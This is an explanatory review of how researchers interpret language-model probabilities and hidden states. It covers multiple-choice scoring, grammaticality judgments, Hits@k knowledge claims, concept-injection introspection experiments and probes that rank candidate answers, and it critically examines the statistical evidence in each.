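OpenBookQA has four options, so random guessing gets 25 percent. Choosing by wording alone gets 10.6 percent, which means the right answers tend to be less common phrases than the wrong ones. Dividing corrects for this. In HellaSwag, a language model wrote the wrong endings, and many of them are strange on their own, so choosing by wording alone gets 43.5 percent. Dividing discards that useful cue. Any gain from dividing therefore depends on how the wrong answers were written as well as on what the model has learned.

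Dividing also assumes that the question raises the probability of right answers more than that of wrong ones. A question about Australia makes both "Sydney" and "Canberra" more probable, and dividing keeps both increases. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that dividing also lowers the score of an answer that suits many questions, because such an answer has a high probability even without a particular question. In their tests, dividing always helped when the prompt did not list the options, but it usually reduced the accuracy of the two strongest models.

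It is less clear that competition was the main problem. To remove competition between wordings, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of questions about causes and effects. The original version of one question compared the probabilities of two reasons after "The bar closed because". The reversed version compares the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored text is now identical, so no wordings compete, and "3 AM" and "3:30AM" score almost the same. They conclude that competition was the main reason plain probability was less accurate.

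Their results support this only weakly. Averaged over eight model sizes, reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain probability by 0.7 points, while dividing raised it by 2.9 points on the original questions. Reversing lowered accuracy for three of the eight sizes. The reversed sentences may read less naturally, which could hide some of the benefit.

### Message and wording

Grammar is a convenient subject for separating wording from content, because a researcher can break a rule of grammar and leave the meaning nearly unchanged. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, use it to work out what a string probability contains. In their account, a writer has a message and puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. The probability of a string s is a sum over all the messages m that could have led to it:

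P(s) = sum over m and g of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here g is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if not, and P(m) is the probability that anyone expresses the message at all. The account assumes that each message has exactly one correct wording and that errors are rare, with a small probability ε. Nearly all the probability of a correct sentence then comes from its own message. A sentence with one error gets most of its probability from the messages of the correct sentences closest to it. After some further approximations,

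log P(correct sentence) ≈ log P(m)

log P(sentence with one error) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + constant

When the two sentences share a message, subtracting one line from the other removes P(m) and leaves only the effect of the error. When their messages differ, P(m) remains and can outweigh that effect. The small model GPT-2 gives a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because people seldom write about more than one moon.

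The account makes three predictions:

1. Across many pairs, the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message.
2. Within a pair, the difference in log-probability goes with the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences.
3. When researchers pool the sentences and ignore the pairing, probability separates correct from incorrect ones poorly, because messages vary so much.

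Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested these predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, with two models for each language. The first prediction held, and the correlation generally weakened as the two sentences in a pair grew further apart in meaning. The second also held in both languages, although only the English data showed a clear weakening as the meanings grew further apart.

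For the third, they pooled English sentences and tried five scores, including plain probability, the average per token, and an average that also subtracts each token's general frequency. No score had an AUC above 0.75. In matched pairs, the correct sentence had the higher probability about 80 percent of the time. An AUC is also a share of pairs, so the two results are comparable, and matching improved on the best score by only about five points. It improved more on plain probability, because the two averages consistently did better than the other scores.

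A comparison of probabilities therefore isolates a property only when the two strings match closely in everything else. That is harder to arrange for facts than for grammar. Nobody can turn "Canberra is the capital of Australia" into a false sentence of the same form without changing a word, and the new word has its own frequency. One way round this is to ask a second question with the same two answers. Suppose that a model gives these probabilities:

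| Question | Sydney | Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| What is the largest city in Australia? | 0.74 | 0.02 |

"Sydney" is the more probable answer to both questions, so the model gets the capital wrong. But asking for the capital instead of the largest city makes "Canberra" eleven times as probable and "Sydney" about half as probable. The general frequency of the two names cannot explain this change, because it is the same for both questions.

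Even if the wording were matched perfectly, probability would still differ from belief. P(m) is the probability that someone expresses the message m, and people repeat some false claims more often than they state the corresponding truths. A model that predicts text well should therefore give a popular misconception a high probability, whatever other information it has.

### The dispute over grammar

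Linguists have argued over whether to ask a model for its judgment or to compare its probabilities. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models from 2022 and early 2023 whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The sentences covered eight constructions, and half were ungrammatical. The researchers asked each model about each sentence ten times, which produced 2,400 answers.

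The models were right 57.2 percent of the time and answered yes 74.7 percent of the time. None beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences, and their answers often changed when the researchers repeated a question. Eighty people who judged the same sentences did about as well as the models on the grammatical ones and much better on the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were insensitive to violations of grammar.

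The lean towards yes is a threshold offset, but correcting it would not have helped much. One of the models, text-davinci-003, was right 55.6 percent of the time and said yes 89.1 percent of the time, so it must have said yes to about 94.7 percent of the grammatical sentences and 83.5 percent of the ungrammatical ones. If its scores for the two kinds of sentence follow bell curves of equal width, these rates give a d′ of about 0.64, and the best possible threshold would raise its accuracy to about 63 percent.

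Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, compared probabilities instead. They paired each of the 80 sentences with a new one that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, then checked whether text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The models did so in all or nearly all pairs for every construction except centre embedding, which nests one clause inside another. People had also done badly on that construction, with 47.1 percent correct.

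The sizes of the differences also correlated with human judgments (−0.74 and −0.67 for the two models). The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more people accepted it. Some of the human "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements with the labels. For example, 43 percent of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as ungrammatical. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) agrees that the results from sentence pairs strongly qualify the earlier negative results.

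Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this held models and people to different standards, because the people had judged one sentence at a time while the models only had to rank two. They argued that if surprisal reflects grammar, some cutoff on it should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best cutoff they found classified 60 percent of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58 percent for text-davinci-003, about the same as the original answers.

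The failure of a single cutoff is weak evidence that the models lacked grammar. The third prediction of Hu, Wilcox and colleagues leads us to expect this failure even from a model that has learned the rules, because the sentences differ in length and message. But Leivada and colleagues are right that success on pairs does not show that a model can judge a single sentence. The pairs show that the probabilities carry information about grammar, but not whether the model can use that information to answer a question.

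Later models did much better when asked directly. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues repeated the direct question with the exact instructions that people had received, including the two permitted replies, C for correct and N for not correct. The two older models stayed near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people did. Leivada and colleagues dispute how Hu, Mahowald and colleagues scored some replies, such as "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which was counted as correct.

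### Prompts and task demands

The grammar dispute is one case of a more general difference between asking a model about text and measuring the probability it assigns to that text. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, studied six models on four tasks. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words (such as "arrow" over "interview" for what an archer releases), judge single sentences, and choose the better of two sentences. For each task, they compared a direct measurement of probability with three prompts that asked about the text.

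Direct measurement was nearly always the most accurate method. Direct and prompted results also tended to correlate less as the task moved away from next-word prediction and as the prompt became less direct. Hu and Levy conclude that a bad answer to a prompt does not prove that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge.

One of their comparisons unfairly favours direct measurement. For single sentences, a prompted answer counted as right only if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No" for a grammatical sentence, or "No" a higher probability than "Yes" for an ungrammatical one. A bias towards "Yes" lowers that score but cannot affect a comparison of two sentence probabilities. The task with two sentences in the prompt is fairer because the researchers averaged over both orders. Every model that was above chance had higher prompted accuracy on this task than on the single-sentence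 one, but direct measurement was still generally more accurate.

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what speakers know, from performance, which is how they use that knowledge on a given occasion. Hu and Levy suggest that the probabilities a model assigns to strings might correspond to its competence, and its answers to its performance. They also cite the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds the opposing view. He argues that a tired or distracted person can correct a slip given more time, but a model's output follows from its weights and its input, so a failure shows a lack of competence. Hu and Levy reply that worked examples or written-out reasoning can also correct a model's errors.

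Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow a different idea from the study of children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can name it themselves. Speaking adds a task demand, which is a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. If models resemble children in this respect, harder ways of asking should lower the performance of weak models more than that of strong ones.

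Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In two reasoning tasks, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose between given answers. In word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model a question about the text with measuring its probabilities directly. The first method in each pair is harder, and the performance gap between the two shrank significantly with model size in three of the four tasks. The gap also shrank during training in the two tasks they followed for one model. But it hardly changed with size in the Pythia family, and the OLMo models stayed near chance in grammar when asked about the text.

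The exception among the four tasks shows that an easier test can also overestimate a model's ability. It used trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as how much a coat costs if a chair costs $10 more and the two together cost $13. A model passed the easier version if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Small models slightly favoured the correct answer over the tempting one, but they gave other answers a much higher probability. Larger models favoured the tempting answer. The small models could therefore look better on this test, although nothing suggests that they had solved the problem.

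### Answers among the top k tokens

A more generous test counts the correct answer as known if it is among the model's k most probable next tokens. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the share of questions on which a model passes this test Hits@k. In their opening example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to the right answer, Olympia. They conclude that models store far more facts than their answers show.

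On questions about the most frequently mentioned entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B had the answer among its top 100 tokens 90.5 percent of the time. Qwen2-1.5B answered 1.2 percent of these questions correctly but had the answer among its top 100 tokens for 75.3 percent. For the top 5 tokens, the paper's text gives Llama 3 8B a score of 57.9 percent, while its detailed results give 37 to 48 percent, depending on how well known the entities are.

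The matching rule is loose. A token counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "Boston" is a hit for "Washington" and "the" is a hit for "Netherlands". If each unrelated token independently has a 1 percent chance of matching by accident, at least one of 100 such tokens will match 63 percent of the time.

Even with exact matching, a model that knew none of the facts could do well. Suppose it knows only what type of answer the question calls for, such as a surname or a city, and how common each possible answer is. Suppose also that there are 1,000 possible answers and that the second most common is right half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If the model lists the answers from most to least common, its rate is

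Hits@k = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000)

The table sets this calculation beside the scores that Tao and colleagues report for the well-known entities.

| k | Ignorant model (calculated) | Qwen2-1.5B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.5% | 23.3% | 48.3% |
| 10 | 39.1% | 32.9% | 61.3% |
| 50 | 60.1% | 59.8% | 83.4% |
| 100 | 69.3% | 75.3% | 90.5% |

The small Qwen model does about as well as the hypothetical ignorant model, and Llama 3 8B does better. This comparison is rough because the number of possible answers varies between questions. At k = 100, the ignorant model's rate would be 88 percent with 200 possible answers and 53 percent with 10,000. A proper baseline would measure how often each question's top k includes the correct answer to a different question of the same type. Tao and colleagues do not report one.

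Tao and colleagues argue that Hits@k measures real knowledge because the gap appears in every domain and because the score ranks models differently from accuracy. Guessing by type and frequency would also produce both results. Llama 2 70B answered 16.0 percent of the well-known questions correctly and Llama 2 13B answered 8.4 percent, but their scores at k = 100 were almost identical, at 70.5 and 70.9 percent. Tao and colleagues infer that larger models do not necessarily remember more, though it seems more likely that Hits@100 is a poor measure of memory. Llama 3's higher scores may also be partly due to its vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, four times the size of Llama 2's, because a larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, which are more likely to share three characters with an answer.

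If a model scores a hit at k = 100 for 69.3 percent of the facts it does not know, a hit is weak evidence that it knows any single fact. Even if a model always scores a hit when it knows the fact, the likelihood ratio is only 1 / 0.693, or about 1.4, which raises a 50 percent probability that it knows the fact to 59 percent. A miss does not prove that the model lacks the fact, because the model may have stored it in a form that the question does not bring out. In the reversal curse, for example, a model that has learned "A is B" cannot complete "B is A".

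Tao and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They let the model answer "unsure", and when it did, they removed that reply and other uninformative tokens, took the most probable token left, and let the model continue from there. On the well-known entities, accuracy rose from 11.2 to 23.0 percent for Llama 3 70B, from 9.8 to 13.6 percent for Llama 3 8B, and from 1.2 to 2.4 percent for Qwen2-1.5B. Some of the recovered answers will be lucky guesses, since a model that can't say "unsure" has to name something. Even if we count them all as knowledge, the gains are far smaller than we would expect from the scores at k = 100.

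## When a rise in the probability of yes means detection

A model that always says "no" may still have detected the fact in question if it gives "yes" a higher probability in the cases where "yes" is correct. But whatever makes "yes" correct in those cases may also raise the probability of "yes" on any question.

Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by changing a model's hidden states and asking it whether anything has changed. They know the correct answer because they control the change, and the model reads the same text either way. Most statements by models about their internal states are much harder to check. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence is mixed on whether models have special access to those states. In one study it describes, models' judgments about grammar matched the probabilities they assigned to strings no better than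 they matched the probabilities other models assigned.

### Adding a concept to the hidden states

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made a vector for each of 50 words, such as "bread". He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. Adding the result to the hidden states in a later conversation inclines the model to talk about bread:

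new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × concept vector

In his concept injection experiment, Lindsey told the model that he would inject a "thought" in half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model first reported detecting something and then named the concept.

At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials. Without an injection, Anthropic's released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials. An injection can also affect what a model writes even when the model doesn't report it. After an injection of "ocean", one model denied having any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

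Lindsey also checked whether injection makes Opus 4.1 say "yes" to everything. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and "yes" answers did not become more common. But he counted answers, so he would have missed a push towards "yes" that was too weak to change them. If a model favors "no" more strongly when asked whether humans can breathe underwater than when asked whether it has an injected thought, the same push could change the second answer but not the first.

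### Looking at probabilities instead of answers

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of "yes" directly in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model that anyone can download. The researchers injected a concept at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first part of a fixed conversation. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The injection could therefore affect the answer only through the numbers that the model had stored for each earlier token, which attention uses when processing later tokens.

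They tested nine concepts, with ten versions of each vector. In one condition, they also gave the model a document that explained how information about earlier states can reach later ones and included the summary of Lindsey's paper.

| Prompt | Probability of "yes", no injection | Probability of "yes", injection |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Question and document | 0.8% | 39.9% |

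When the prompt contained only the question, the model answered "no" almost every time, and an injection made "yes" only 1.5 times as probable. When the prompt also included the document, an injection made "yes" about 50 times as probable. A prompt's threshold offset cannot explain either rise, because the prompt is the same with and without an injection.

### Why percentage points mislead

Probabilities are a poor scale for comparing these rises, because the same push has a different effect depending on where the probability starts. Log-odds avoid this problem. For a probability p, they are

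log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the log-odds of "yes" equal the margin. With the question only, the log-odds rose from about −6.2 to −5.8, a shift of +0.4. With the document, they rose from −4.8 to −0.4, a shift of +4.4. Because the percentages are rounded, the first shift could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.8.

The document raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.4 even without an injection. If an injection had then added only 0.4, the probability would have risen from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. The document must therefore also have increased the shift caused by the injection.

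The next table shows what each shift would do to questions with different starting points.

| Starting probability of "yes" | After +0.4 | After +4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0015% | 0.08% |
| 0.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| 50% | 59.9% | 98.8% |
| 99.9% | 99.93% | 99.999% |

To test for a general push towards "yes", Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts before 34 control questions. The answer was clearly "no" for 16 of them and clearly "yes" for eight. The average probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points in both groups. This is weak evidence against a uniform push, since even a push of +4.4 would barely change a probability already close to 0% or 100%.

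The better test is a group of six questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Without an injection, the probability of "yes" was about 50 percent. A uniform shift of +4.4 would have raised it by about 49 points, but it rose by at most 8.0 points, a shift of only about 0.3. The injection therefore shifted the answer towards "yes" much more for the question about injected thoughts than for these questions.

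That conclusion depends on averages, which can hide differences between questions. If three of the six questions started near 0 percent and three near 100, their average would also be 50 percent, but +4.4 would barely move any of them. A large rise on one question could also cancel a large fall on another.

The 39.9 percent is also an average, so it could come from a moderate shift in every run, or from "yes" becoming nearly certain in about 39 percent of runs and nothing changing in the other 61 percent. In the second case, a general push towards "yes" would raise a 50 percent question by about 20 points on average instead of 49. That is still well above 8 points, so the test holds as long as the individual questions started near 50 percent.

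The model was often unsure about four other questions whose correct answer was "no", such as whether snakes have eyelids. The probability of yes on these questions moved by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions it moved more than on the question about injection, though not with the explanatory document. At least one of the four must have shifted by more than 1 in log-odds, because a shift of 1 or less cannot raise any probability by 25.8 points. Injection therefore affects some unrelated answers, but four questions are too few to show which ones.

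### Confusion instead of a push

Injection might also make a model less certain of everything, which would move its margin towards zero on every question. *Introspection or confusion?* reports this shift on both introspection and control questions in Mistral 22B and several smaller models, and attributes it to "confusion" or noise.

The factual questions can test whether a uniform loss of certainty explains the rise, but questions that start at 50 percent cannot, because their margin is already zero. To get from −4.8 to −0.4, the margin must shrink to about a twelfth of its size. The same shrinkage would raise the probability of yes on a factual question from 0.001 percent to about 27 percent, but the average for the factual questions moved by less than 0.2 points. The factual questions therefore count against a uniform loss of certainty, while the ambiguous questions count against a uniform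 push.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. Across the same 16 prompts, the random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. The size of the disturbance alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, but concept vectors might still share a property that favours "yes".

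### The same shift on unrelated questions

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found a general push towards "yes" in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept into the tokens of one sentence and asked whether the model had detected it. Without an injection, the margin of "yes" over "no" was −3.96. Injecting at the first layer with the highest strength raised it by 3.19 on average, which left it below zero. But the margin rose in 97.3 percent of trials, which looks like excellent detection.

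When they injected the same vectors and asked factual questions whose correct answer was "no", the margin rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. The more important result is that the shifts differed by only 0.01 on average, since the correlation would be just as high if one shift were always twice the other. According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), real detection on this test would produce a large shift on the question about injection and almost none on the others.

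If the result had been reported in percentage points, it could easily have been mistaken for detection. When the margin starts at −3.96, a rise of 3.19 increases the probability of yes from about 2 percent to 32 percent. For a factual question with a margin of −12, nearly the same rise would increase the probability from 0.0006 percent to about 0.015 percent, which would look like no change.

But the same model did well on tasks where a greater tendency to say "yes" could not improve its score. Hahami and colleagues showed it ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and compared its logits for the numbers 1 to 10. At the best combination of layer and strength, the altered sentence's number had the highest logit 88 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, the model picked the stronger injection up to 83 percent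 of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Both abilities disappeared when they injected at later layers.

A push towards "yes" cannot explain either result, because every answer was a number and each sentence was the correct answer in some trials. The hidden states clearly contained information about where the injection was, and attention offers a simple explanation for how the model used it. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, the attention of all 32 heads in the next layer rose most for the altered sentence. The model can therefore locate the disturbance with the same mechanism it uses to read text. However, the test supplied the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so it did not measure whether the model would have reported an injection without them.

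### Control questions that resemble the real one

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injected thought in up to 54 percent of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 32 percent. Neither model reported one in the trials without an injection. Injection again showed little sign of pushing the models towards "yes" on plain factual questions.

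The results changed when the control questions resembled the question about injection. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that on half the trials they would give it the feeling of having hands, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. After a concept injection at layer 30, it said "yes" 29 percent of the time. They asked in the same way whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, and it said "yes" 16.3 percent of the time. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

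They also showed each model a conversation with another model and asked whether the other model had an injected thought. At many layers, the models answered "yes" about as often as when asked about themselves, although nothing in the conversation indicated the answer.

Injection can therefore push the model towards "yes" on only one style of prompt, and questions about penguins or breathing underwater won't reveal this. At the layers where the question about the other model had little effect, Qwen still reported its own injected thoughts more often than it agreed with any of the false claims. This difference is the best evidence of detection in the experiment, and it is smaller than the raw detection rate.

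### Other models and other documents

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated their experiment with two larger models. The effect was stronger in Qwen2.5-72B. With the explanatory document, the probabilities of a correct "yes" and a correct "no" averaged 88.6 percent, compared with 69.6 percent for the 32B model. But other documents also helped the larger model, so the explanation itself was less important.

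Llama 3.3 70B did the opposite. With only the question, injection raised the probability of "yes" by 50.5 points. With the explanatory document, the model said "yes" 97 percent of the time without an injection. The reported accuracy of 37.9 percent implies that it said "yes" only about 73 percent of the time with one, so a "yes" was slight evidence against an injection.

A reversal also occurred in the 32B model. A poetic text about attention and memory raised the probability of "yes" to 47 percent without an injection, and injecting a concept then lowered it. Neither a uniform push towards "yes" nor a loss of certainty would lower a probability that starts just below 50 percent. But the reversals mean that no fixed rule for reading the probability of "yes" works for every prompt, so researchers have to test each prompt with known injections first.

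### Which concept it was

A model that has information about an injection may also have information about which concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the 32B model a numbered list of the nine concepts in random order and asked for the number of the injected one. They measured the result in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, and identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

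Applying the logit lens at layer 62 recovered 0.61 bits when the prompt contained only the question about injected thoughts, and 1.05 bits when it also included the explanatory document. The best of the 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits. The average of 1.05 bits leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely concepts.

Accuracy varied widely by concept. With the explanatory document, the reading was right 99.7 percent of the time for "programming" and 95.6 percent for "truth", but these two concepts also made up three quarters of all the answers. For "cats" and "bread", it was right less than 0.5 percent of the time. Average accuracy over all nine concepts was about 30 percent, compared with 11 percent by chance.

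A push towards "yes" cannot make the model pick the right number from a shuffled list. But the stored numbers might still contain the concept, and the model could then match it to the list without detecting that anyone had put it there. Lederman and Mahowald raise this objection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it and also note that detection was at chance with the prompt that had the most information about the concept.

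In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the models often reported an injection and then named the wrong concept. If Qwen had partial information about the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer, but 74.8 percent of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses were "apple". When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less when the injection was at the later layers. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that a correct name comes mainly from the injected concept's continuing influence on the reply.

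These results are compatible with the 1.05 bits because choosing from nine given words is easier than naming one of 821 concepts without a list. Hidden states can also contain information that doesn't contribute to the model saying "yes".

### The rise and fall inside the model

The logit lens shows a much larger effect inside the model than in its answers. In the 32B model, injection had little effect on the lens's probability of "yes" until about layer 48. The difference between runs with and without an injection was greatest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent after an injection. The difference then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

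Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their models denied any injection. In the middle layers, injection often multiplied the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" by 10 to 1,000, but later layers reversed the rise. On the plain factual questions they used for comparison, injection mostly lowered this ratio or left it unchanged. However, their questions about hands and cows had shown that plain questions can miss a push towards "yes".

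The probability of "yes" may fall in the last layers because the model detects the injection and then suppresses the report, or because those layers weigh the evidence for "yes" against other evidence. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback, a lack of such reports in ordinary text, or the strangeness of the question could cause the fall, but they did not test any of these.

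*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides more direct evidence from another model, Gemma 3 27B. The researchers used a separately trained approximation of the multilayer perceptrons to break their computation into features, each of which responds to some pattern in the hidden states. Certain features in the later layers, which the researchers call gates, promote "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Many features just after the injection layer respond to different kinds of disturbance, and together they make the gates less active.

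The gates help to cause the model's answer. Returning them to their normal activity during an injection reduced reports of detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent, and copying their activity from injected runs into normal ones produced false reports up to 25.1 percent of the time.

This circuit also responds to more than a single "yes" direction. For 23.3 percent of the pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported detection both with the difference between the two concepts' vectors and with the opposite of that difference. If these vectors worked only by pushing the model along a "yes" direction, one of the two should have pushed it towards "no".

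In a further test, the researchers removed a direction in the hidden states that is involved in refusing requests. Correct reports of injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false ones rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The researchers conclude that the model can detect injections better than it normally shows. A lower threshold for reporting injections could explain much of this change, and the model may not have become any better at detecting them. Under the equal-width model from signal detection theory, the rates after removal give a d′ of about 1.8. With the same d′ and 10.8 percent correct reports, the false-report rate would be about 0.1 percent, which is hard to distinguish from zero without thousands of trials.

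It is also doubtful that training merely taught the model to hide an ability it already had. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported injected thoughts about 40 percent of the time, whether or not a thought had been injected. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, could tell whether a thought had been injected only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which also reduced false reports to almost zero.

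In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided yes-or-no questions. They injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens or at none, and the model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right token on 44 to 66 percent of trials with an injection and correctly answered "none" on 63 to 89 percent of trials without one, averaged over six sets of labels. The researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so typical concepts would probably give lower figures.

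They found that one group of attention heads, in the middle layers, influences whether the model reports any change, while another, in a later layer, helps select the token. When the researchers replaced the first group's outputs with those it produces without an injection, the models tended to answer "none" even though the second group still carried the location. This is a clear case of latent discrimination, and it is stronger evidence than a lens reading because the researchers changed the answer by changing the heads' outputs.

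### An injection or anything unusual

Even a response that is specific to changes in the hidden states might not be specific to injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B distinguished injections from normal trials with few false reports. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without directly changing its hidden states. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, both models often labelled these trials as injections. When the researchers added manipulation of the text as a third choice, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

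Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to anything unusual. They point out that a model could follow a simple rule and report an altered state whenever a hidden state exceeded a certain size. Its reports would often be right, but it would not need to represent its own states as such. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a manipulated prompt also changes the hidden states, so a model might detect the change correctly and be wrong only about its source.

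Their own experiment contains a similar confusion. In one condition, they falsely told the 32B model that they had fine-tuned its weights to favour a concept, and asked whether it detected the fine-tuning. With the explanatory document, its answers separated injected from normal runs with 84 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent when the prompt described the injection truthfully. The probability of "yes" helped identify runs with an injection, even though "yes" was the wrong answer to the question about fine-tuning.

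## Ranking candidate answers from hidden states

A question such as "Who wrote this book?" has thousands of possible answers, so a tendency to answer "yes" does not help a model pick one. Researchers studying such questions collect many candidate answers, score each one and check whether the right answers score highest.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each question from small open models. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the answer proper, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence, to predict whether the answer was right. Then they had the probe choose one of the 30. These are the results for Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia questions:

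| Questions | Greedy answer | Most frequent of 30 | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly right, with some errors | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time, right answer at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |

One question was which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once, and the probe picked Blaenavon.

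The 53 percent is less surprising than it looks because the researchers grouped these questions together for having a wrong most frequent answer. Any second score that makes different mistakes would do well on them. Over all the trivia questions, the probe beat the most frequent answer by four points, but the probe did three points worse than the most frequent answer for the version of Mistral not trained to follow instructions. The gains were larger on other tasks. On sentences that test which person a pronoun refers to, the same version of Mistral got 83 percent right with the probe, compared with 62 percent with the most frequent answer.

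### Knowledge as a share of pairs

A probe that chooses among samples can't find a right answer that the model never produced. Gekhman and colleagues therefore added the right answer to the candidates when it was missing, and they defined knowledge by how well a score ranks the whole set. For one question, they form every pair of one right and one wrong answer:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

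Each wording of the right answer counts separately, so "NYC" and "New York City" both have to score higher than "Boston". A tie counts as a failure, whereas AUC counts it as half a success. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question, although the experiment used only one. If K is 1, the model has perfect knowledge of the fact according to that score.

An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

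### Four scores for one bus

One question for Gemma 2 9B was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. With two right answers and four wrong ones, there are eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues compared a probe with three external scores. The first is the probability of the answer, and the second is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The third, called P(True), is the probability that the model would call a proposed answer correct when shown it with the question.

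| Answer | Right? | Probability | Mean per token | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs won by "Volvo Buses" | | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
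| Pairs won by "Volvo" | | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **K** | | **0.375** | **0.25** | **0.625** | **1** |

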